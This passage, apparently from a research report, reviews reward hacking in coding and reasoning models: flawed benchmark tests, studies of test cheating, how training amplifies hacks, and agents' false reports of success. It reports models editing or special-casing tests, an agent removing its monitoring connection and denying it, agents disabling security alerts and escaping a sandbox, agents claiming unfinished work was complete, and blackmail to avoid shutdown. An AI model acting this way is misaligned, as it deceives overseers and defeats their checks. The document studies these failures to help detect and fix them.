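Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct patch that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

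Even if the remaining 362 tasks have no flaws, the flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated 5% to 10%. METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of 27 issues, but it had not chosen those patches at random. If a test that rejects a correct patch were used for training, it would give that patch a reward of 0 and teach the model to avoid it.

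Models sometimes passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task came from. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, so passing the tests might reflect memorization as well as skill.

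OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed some broken ones. Human reviewers found that tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

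### Database queries that return the right table

Counting the false positives in a training run is usually hard because somebody has to read the accepted work. An exception is text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. The checker runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database, and gives a reward of 1 if the results match. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues described how this reward goes wrong and how they improved it.

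Suppose someone asks how much a customer spends per order on average. A correct query adds up the item prices in each order and then averages the totals, while a wrong one averages the individual item prices. If the customer bought a $10 book and a $20 book in separate orders, both queries return $15. If the customer bought both books in one order, the correct query returns $30, but the wrong one still returns $15. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) gives an example of a query with this mistake that earned the full reward because each of the customer's orders contained one item.

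The team found such cases with VeriEQL, a program that tests whether two queries give the same results on every database up to a certain size. On average, 32.8% of the queries that earned a reward were not equivalent to the reference query. This share did not fall as the model improved.

Many of the reference queries were also wrong. SQL experts examined 2,500 training tasks from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and corrected 52% of the reference queries. For example, the reference query for a question about tweets with over 1,000 likes looked for tweets with more than 10. A language model helped with the review, and 90.6% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors, so the review depended on the experts.

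The team also cut the reward from 1 to 0.8 for a query that returned the right table but failed VeriEQL's test. The cut was small because VeriEQL cannot handle every query. The model now also lost points if it did not restate and check the background information that came with a question, such as the definition of "sodium-free". The table gives approximate results for the model Kimi-K2.6 on 498 test problems with corrected reference queries.

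| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 81% |
| Original data, new reward | 74% |
| Corrected data, standard reward | 89% |
| Corrected data, new reward | 91% |
| Corrected data, new reward, most common result of 16 attempts | 93% |

People score about 93% on BIRD, though on a different set of problems. Most of the model's remaining mistakes came from ambiguous questions that it had interpreted reasonably.

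Training on the original data left the model worse than no training, even with the improved reward and almost four times as many tasks. The model had learned the errors in the reference queries. Many questions require the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which prevents a query from counting the same person or item twice, but the reference queries often omitted it. A model trained on these queries used the keyword correctly in only five of 30 problems that needed it.

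This is good evidence that a reliable checker can produce large gains, but the checker was reliable because of human judgement. The experts knew whether a reference query was right, and they applied that knowledge once, before training, instead of rating millions of outputs. The method does not help with questions the experts could not have answered themselves.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate gaming

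All the failures described so far could be honest mistakes that a programmer in a hurry might make, such as forgetting lists with an even number of items, skipping the documentation or averaging the wrong column. In its 2025 study, METR ruled out deliberate gaming as the cause. The agent could not see the tests, so it could not write code just to satisfy them. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

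Developers can do a lot about honest mistakes, such as adding tests for neglected inputs or having a reviewer tell the agent to write missing documentation. Training on tests alone won't teach an agent to structure code clearly or document it well, because neither earns any reward. METR suggests that language models acting as judges might reward both, if their judgements prove reliable enough.

Deliberate exploitation of the tests is harder to correct, because an agent that looks for gaps in the old tests can do the same with new ones. A misleading summary from the agent also makes review harder, since reviewers may rely on it to decide which parts of a long patch to read.

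## Models that exploit faulty tests

A coding agent that exploits faulty tests gets the same reward as one that solves the task, so training can reinforce either behavior. Which one becomes more common depends partly on the model and partly on the fault in the tests. A fault that accepts a single odd program does little damage, but a model can come to rely on a trick that works on every task.

### How often models cheat

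When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A median function written this way might recognize the lists used in the tests and return the expected numbers without computing a median. Sometimes the model changed the tests instead.

A month later, OpenAI described similar behaviour in a reasoning model during training. The model had found ways to avoid running the tests properly, and these worked in most of its coding tasks. It often wrote its plan in its reasoning, so a second language model could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. When OpenAI penalized the model for such reasoning, it mostly kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan.

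Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a passing solution may be honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this uncertainty by altering tests to contradict the task description. If a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test requires 3. In another version, they kept the original test and added one that conflicted with it. They told the agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

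GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the problems with one altered test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more often than the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, against instructions. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing programs that gave different results when called twice with the same input.

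Small changes to the prompt had large effects on how often models cheated. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests when the prompt told them to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. A cheating rate measured in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another.

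The best current models seem to cheat much less on ordinary work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table also includes rates from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

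| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cannot be compared with those from ImpossibleBench, because Gray Swan's tasks can be completed honestly and its definition of cheating covers more than exploiting tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The worst cases can also be serious even when the average rate is low. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

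### When training amplifies a hack

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are honest solutions and 1% are hacks, and that the checker accepts both and rejects the other 97%. If each update multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, solutions remain twice as common as hacks. Once nearly every answer passes, hacks make up about a third of all answers, up from 1%, even though training never favoured them over solutions.

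Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this case as a baseline. If training reached the exact optimum of the usual objective, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the probability of an answer y would be proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is its original probability, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so their ratio stays as it was in the original model.

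Real training instead takes many small steps, and all questions share the same weights. An honest solution usually solves one problem, while a hack may work on thousands. Let u be the share of questions on which the checker accepts a particular hack, and V the model's average pass rate. With advantages measured from the average reward, as in GRPO, the hack gets 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. If the hack is equally likely on every question, and all questions affect one another equally, its average push is

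u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A hack tends to become more common relative to honest solutions when it works on a larger share of questions than the model currently passes. At a pass rate of 3%, training reinforces a hack that works on half of the questions (0.50 − 0.03 = +0.47) and discourages one that works on 1% of them (0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02). The threshold rises with the pass rate, so a hack can spread early in training and become less common later.

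If hacks grow even modestly faster than solutions, the advantage compounds quickly. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are solutions and 1% are hacks, and that each round doubles solutions and multiplies hacks by 2.5, both relative to rejected answers. Hacks overtake solutions in the fourth round.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested the effect on a tiny model that answered 64 single-digit multiplication questions. The model had only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. The team varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer but kept the checker's error rate constant.

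Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one question, but raised it to an average of 16% when a single wrong answer worked on all of them. When the team gave each question its own weights, it made almost no difference whether the questions shared a wrong answer, which is good evidence that shared weights cause the effect.

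The 16% is an average of ten runs with very different results. One ended at 56%, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting point. With steps three times as large, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. A widely accepted hack did better than a rare one at every step size that didn't break training, but whether its share grew depended on the settings.

### Leaky tests and universal shortcuts

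The theory predicts that ordinary gaps in tests should do limited harm, because each gap lets through different wrong programs. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, registering the main predictions in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python problems. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, and the other had to pass a separate set of about 105 per problem.

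The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs made different mistakes, so training had no common trick to reinforce.

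Only about half of the supposed errors were actually wrong code, so the raw count makes the original tests look worse than they were. Zhang found the same general pattern in two other small models but made no claim about larger models or much longer training. A stronger model might exploit the tests in a way that these models never tried.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut that works on every task in which a model must find a rule for sorting trains. The model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains the model was shown, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

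The team detected this by renaming the trains and rechecking the same answer, which still works if it is a real rule but fails if it is a list of names. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had gone through RLVR, regularly used the shortcut, mostly on the harder tasks, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

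These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models with different checkers. The model trained with the original checker increasingly relied on the shortcut, while the one whose checker renamed the trains hardly used it. This controlled comparison is strong evidence that the checker caused the difference, though the study covers only one type of puzzle.

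A model can also learn to hack tests from the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit the file containing the tests. The answer is easy to check without those tests, so the researchers could measure exactly how often a passing model had cheated.

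Researchers first trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions passed the tests, but about 1.2% passed by cheating. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then learned to cheat on most problems, and in the final evaluation they cheated more than 96% of the time. If training had only preserved the proportion of cheating in the examples, about 1% of accepted answers would have been cheats. The cheating also carried over to other programming problems.

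Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after preparation with the same examples. Without those examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat, although editing the tests would have worked on every problem for all eight. A model learns such a hack only if it tries it often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Why random errors do less harm

Most studies that find an unreliable checker hardly matters make the checker's errors random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed all the verdicts for a group of answers with probability p, with a new random draw each time the question came up. Reversed verdicts train the model in the wrong direction, but over many draws they cancel only part of the correct signal. This leaves 1 − 2p of the usual signal, which is what the formula 1 − p − n gives when both error rates equal p. When p is 20%, 60%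 of the signal remains, and the useful signal vanishes only when p reaches 50%.

In experiments on Python problems, error rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, and 30% lowered it by about two. The estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers seemed to do more harm than reversing them for whole groups, since it also disrupted the comparison within each group.

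A persistent fault accepts the same wrong answer every time, so its effects on training add up instead of cancelling out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that accepting any answer with the word "python" almost destroyed a model's ability to do arithmetic. The models wrote a program for the calculation and made up its output, so they stopped practising arithmetic.

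When the trigger for full reward was the word "Certainly", the models added it to the start of an otherwise normal solution. Accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off, because wrong answers with the word earned as much as right ones. A checker that accepted answers close to the right number had a similar effect. By about step 50 nearly every answer passed, which left the models little to learn from.

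Egashira and colleagues also made the checker reject correct answers in a certain format. This slowed training but had little effect on the final result, because the models learned to avoid the format. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme version in which the checker rejected answers in English and the model switched to Chinese.

A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage its errors will do. The rate can start very low because the model rarely writes output that triggers the error, then rise towards 100% as the model learns to write such output every time. The studies seem to conflict mostly because they tested different kinds of error.

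### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on tests could change how a model behaved in unrelated situations. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments used in Anthropic's production training. Once it had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent.

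Anthropic found three measures that each reduced the problem: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last measure, the model still learned to cheat but showed little of the other misconduct. A plausible explanation is that an allowed shortcut doesn't teach a model to break rules in general. If so, the honest-looking mistakes in Zhang's experiment would be less likely to teach general rule-breaking, though that study did not test this.

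In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a more general account of why traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* breaks down the change in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The reasoning resembles the calculation with u. A general habit of looking for whatever earns reward can gain in every environment, while a narrow trick gains only in the one it suits. This is awkward for developers, who often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks.

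Evidence that RLVR produces such a habit is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A single course project on a different model cannot refute the original result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always have this effect.

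Cheating can spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a successful cheat and 32% among those that had not. A team that catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from the shared record.

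### Finding and fixing the faults

Developers can look for faults in a checker before a model does. Fuzzing, a standard method in software security, feeds a program many strange inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to checkers with deliberate bugs. The mathematics checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers because it took the first number in a response as the result. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text as proof of a result, and to zero when it ran hidden tests.

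Zero here means only that the checker rejected every wrong answer the fuzzer produced. The bugs were also simple, and random search usually found one within two attempts. A stricter checker may also be able to parse fewer kinds of answers. In a comparison of two open-source mathematics checkers, the stricter one accepted none of the 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, while the other accepted ten. However, the stricter checker could parse only 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for the other. It still accepted all 40 right answers, so its strictness did little harm in this case.

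Writing better tests is harder for real software. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled, an AI attacker working from feedback found a wrong patch that passed the tests. When language models wrote new tests to catch such patches, 61.9% of them rejected the correct patch.

Changing what the agent can do may be easier. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance but prevented only cheating that involved editing them. Letting agents report a faulty task and stop reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

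Developers with limited time should start with the faults that training is most likely to reinforce. In the multiplication experiment, two fixes that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, depending on whether they removed mistakes that the model repeated across questions. For ordinary leaky tests, a small audit may be enough to find the worst cases. Zhang took 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and looked for those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The results closely predicted where training would later reward wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests cut the amount of wrong code rewarded by about half.

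All these methods require information beyond the checker's verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why the reward curve is not enough. If a share p of answers pass and a fraction q of those that pass are hacks, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 54% to 48%.

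They then prove that even a complete record of training can't reliably show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. Their proof compares two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is right and another in which some are wrong. Training produces the same answers and rewards in both, so a monitor using only this record can't reliably distinguish them. The proof allows any definition of correctness that fits the checker's verdicts. A reviewer who knows what the task requires can do better by using that knowledge, which the record doesn't contain.

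Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that check whether selected accepted answers are correct, and use the results to adjust each update. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and this adjustment reversed the decline. It is less clear how many audits a developer would need in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which using a trusted checker on every tenth step kept accuracy from levelling off too early, but the checker was needed on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept writing the word that had triggered the false reward. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

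An audit also needs a way to recognize a correct answer. A short program can do this for the number game or the train puzzles, but a large software project may need an expert to read the code and run it on new inputs.

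## False reports of success by coding and reasoning models

Tests score a coding agent's work but not the summary it writes for reviewers, so a false summary doesn't lower its score. There may be no tests for a literature review or an experimental plan, in which case a person or a language model judges the work, based partly on the agent's own description of it.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a model has failed at a task and must report to a judge. If it claims success, the judge catches the false claim with probability d and gives no reward, and otherwise gives a reward of 1. The claim is therefore worth 1 − d on average. If admitting the failure earns h, training favours the false claim whenever

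1 − d > h

Most training gives no reward for a failed attempt, even if the model admits the failure (h = 0). A false claim of success then has a higher expected reward than an honest report, unless the judge catches every false claim. If the judge catches 95% of false claims and an undetected one earns 1, each false claim earns 0.05 on average.

A penalty for caught false claims can make it better for the model to admit failure. If the judge catches a fraction d of false claims and the penalty is c, a false claim earns (1 − d) − dc on average. When the judge catches 80% of them, that average is 0.2 without a penalty and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 with c = 0.5. If admitting failure earns nothing (h = 0), it is the better choice once d is above 1/(1 + c), which is two-thirds when c = 0.5.

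A larger penalty would work with a weaker judge, but judges also reject some true reports. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of them, a true report of success earns an average reward of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 when c = 0.5. When c = 9, the average is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so a model that had done the work would gain nothing by reporting it. Training can also lower d, because rewarding claims that escape detection teaches the model to write more like them.

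All this assumes that somebody grades the report. If nobody does, a false claim and an admission earn the same.

### Reports that nobody grades

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens to a model's honesty when the reward does not depend on it. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to admit when its solution had failed. They then trained it on Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target, and rewarded only correct solutions. They ran this training 20 times, changing only the random seed.

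The 20 models were about equally good at the game, solving 34% to 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures and mostly stopped without comment in the remaining failures. Among 19 models with 7 billion parameters, false claims ranged from 2% to 59%.

Training had no consistent effect on how often the smaller models admitted failures. The average rate fell from 68% to 63%, but half of the models ended above the starting rate. Tiny differences in computation determined whether a model's rate rose or fell. Changing only how the computer divided up each batch, which affects only rounding errors, produced admission rates ranging from 19% to 85%.

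The instability extended beyond honesty, and apparently any behaviour that training leaves unspecified can drift. The team also taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and after training the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

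The models were small and the tasks were simple, and smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same wide spread. Still, a developer who repeats a training recipe and gets the same accuracy cannot assume the new model will be as honest as the old one.

### Invented actions and a removed monitor

Larger models have made false reports since the first reasoning models appeared. In 2024, Futurism described a case in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to provide references. Its reasoning included a statement that it could not retrieve web addresses and should "format plausible ones".

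In April 2025, the nonprofit Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. In another, it gave a large number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error.

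OpenAI's own figures from August 2025 suggest that such behaviour became less common. In a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI classified 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. In a test that asked about images the researchers had removed, o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

A more serious case came to light in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI had asked an agent to migrate a program. The agent removed the program's connection to a system that monitors agents for misbehaviour, because the reference version it was trying to match had no such connection. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. A few days earlier, another agent had turned off automatic alerts to the security team,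 treating an old instruction not to send messages during a search as permission.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that their behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, or too much determination to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

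### Greenblatt's account of unfinished work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described in detail what working with these agents is usually like in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where a program could not easily check them.

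In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on other things while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at certain points. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them, and it did not add the interruptions. All the existing tests passed because they were still running the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent replied that it had not.

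Stricter procedures helped only partly. Greenblatt gave the agent a checklist and used a program that let the agent stop only after printing a statement that the checklist was complete. The agent sometimes printed the statement without completing the checklist. It also cited time constraints that did not exist.

A second agent reviewing the work usually described it more accurately, but the first agent's write-up could mislead it, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Runs that cheated could also get better reviews than honest runs that achieved more. Tailored measures fixed about 80% of one of the problems that bothered Greenblatt most and half of another.

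Greenblatt suspects the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. Training may have rewarded the model for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. The inequality predicts this when a judge misses some false claims, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the prediction against the actual rewards.

The account has other limits, most of which Greenblatt points out. Much of the work involved unusually hard tasks that agents carried out for long periods without supervision, and he expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He reports only his own experience and doesn't count how many tasks went wrong. Some of the failures might reflect a lack of ability. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

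### Lies, carelessness and mistaken belief

A false report is a lie if the model makes it despite having evidence that it is false, and careless if the model never checked. A model can also believe its own false report because it trusts an earlier write-up, whether by itself or by another agent.

The o1-preview case is close to a plain lie, because the model mentions in its reasoning that it lacks the ability, just before planning around this. Halstead and Westover found similar cases in o3-mini, for example when they asked it to work through a program exactly as written and give the result. They note that in models that don't reason in writing, such a failure might equally be a hallucination or an attempt to please the user. They suggest that the deception could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before answering.

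A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it is aware of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Lost reasoning may explain some of o3's false accounts. OpenAI's system removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had found a number, the model might have had no record of what it did. Transluce suggested that it then made up a plausible history. That could explain the copying error, but not the first claim to have run code.

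Another test is to ask the agent directly. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously deliberate way, and they usually admitted an omission as soon as he asked. In one case, an agent setting up new computers reported that it had finished, although the script had printed errors. When questioned, it acknowledged that the script had failed. The information was therefore available to the agent, but the question may have prompted it to look at the errors again. Greenblatt also gives little weight to a model's explanations of its motives, which may be no better than another AI's reading of the transcript.

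An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that information about a failure may not be enough to make a model admit it. In the models' training examples, a blank line came before each admission. Inserting one after a failed attempt made the models admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them any more consistent.

The cause of a false report affects which remedies can work. Rewarding a model for admitting failure can discourage lies, but it doesn't help when the model hasn't detected its failure. A careless agent needs an incentive to check its work, and an agent that relies on a false write-up needs evidence from another source.

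### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model might also learn to be honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. The o3 experiment described earlier, by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing what the models believed about their grader.

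All the versions came from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what leadership demanded, so the models had no example to imitate.

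In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool. It could then complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted completion changed little. Believing that the grader wanted honesty almost stopped the lying. The late version also showed the larger gap in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

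The team repeated the experiment with coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. Later versions again followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with European law. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less during training. This is good evidence that the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority in the documents.

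The evidence on training stages is limited because it comes from a single run and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Both beliefs made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty. The released version of o3 also had safety training, so the 87% does not describe the model that people used.

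The method did give sensible results on models with known tendencies. For example, Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that edited its unit tests. Beliefs about the grader changed this version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

### Leike and Greenblatt on current models

In January 2026, *Alignment is not solved* reported that models had become more honest. A year earlier, Jan Leike of Anthropic had worried that more training on outcomes might make them less honest each year by teaching them to please graders. At the time, o3 often lied and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates.

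Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI agent puts the tested model into a scenario, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model reads the transcript and scores it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

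A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic found a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 especially likely to recognize tests and removed it from training. The model trained without it recognized fewer tests and misbehaved less, so Leike concluded that awareness of testing explained only a minor part of the improvement.

The remedies were fairly simple. For example, to stop agents from blackmailing people who planned to shut them down, Anthropic added training examples to imitate, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for its reward model. The measured rate of blackmail then fell to almost zero. Because these methods rely on examples and learned judgements, the improvement is evidence against the idea that automatic checkers produced the largest gains in every part of supervision.

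Greenblatt does not address Leike's post, but he doubts that measurements of this kind capture the behaviour he saw. Both accounts cover Opus 4.5, which had the best results in the Anthropic audits but left Greenblatt's code conversion half done. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic has overfitted to its own metrics and to the ways its staff use the models. Misbehaviour is also most common near the limit of what a model can do. As models improve, a fixed set of tests falls further below that limit, so the results look better even if people who give the new model harder work see no improvement.

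Anthropic later described another model, Mythos Preview, as its best aligned to date. Greenblatt points out that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, roughly the same rate as earlier models.

Both accounts can be right, because they cover different failures. A judge who reads a transcript can easily see that a model has threatened somebody, but may need to understand a research project as well as the agent does to see that the agent has left out the hardest fifth of it. Neither account gives a rate of false reports on long tasks that are hard to check, which would show how far the two disagree.

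They also agree on more than their titles suggest. Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" and reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite months of research. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on work of similar difficulty relative to the models' abilities. He thought the problems would very likely persist on work where experts often disagree.

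### Paying models to admit failure

Raising h, the reward for admitting failure, would help satisfy the inequality, but the model may then give up too easily. If it solves 20% of problems and h is 0.4, giving up on every problem yields twice the average reward of trying.

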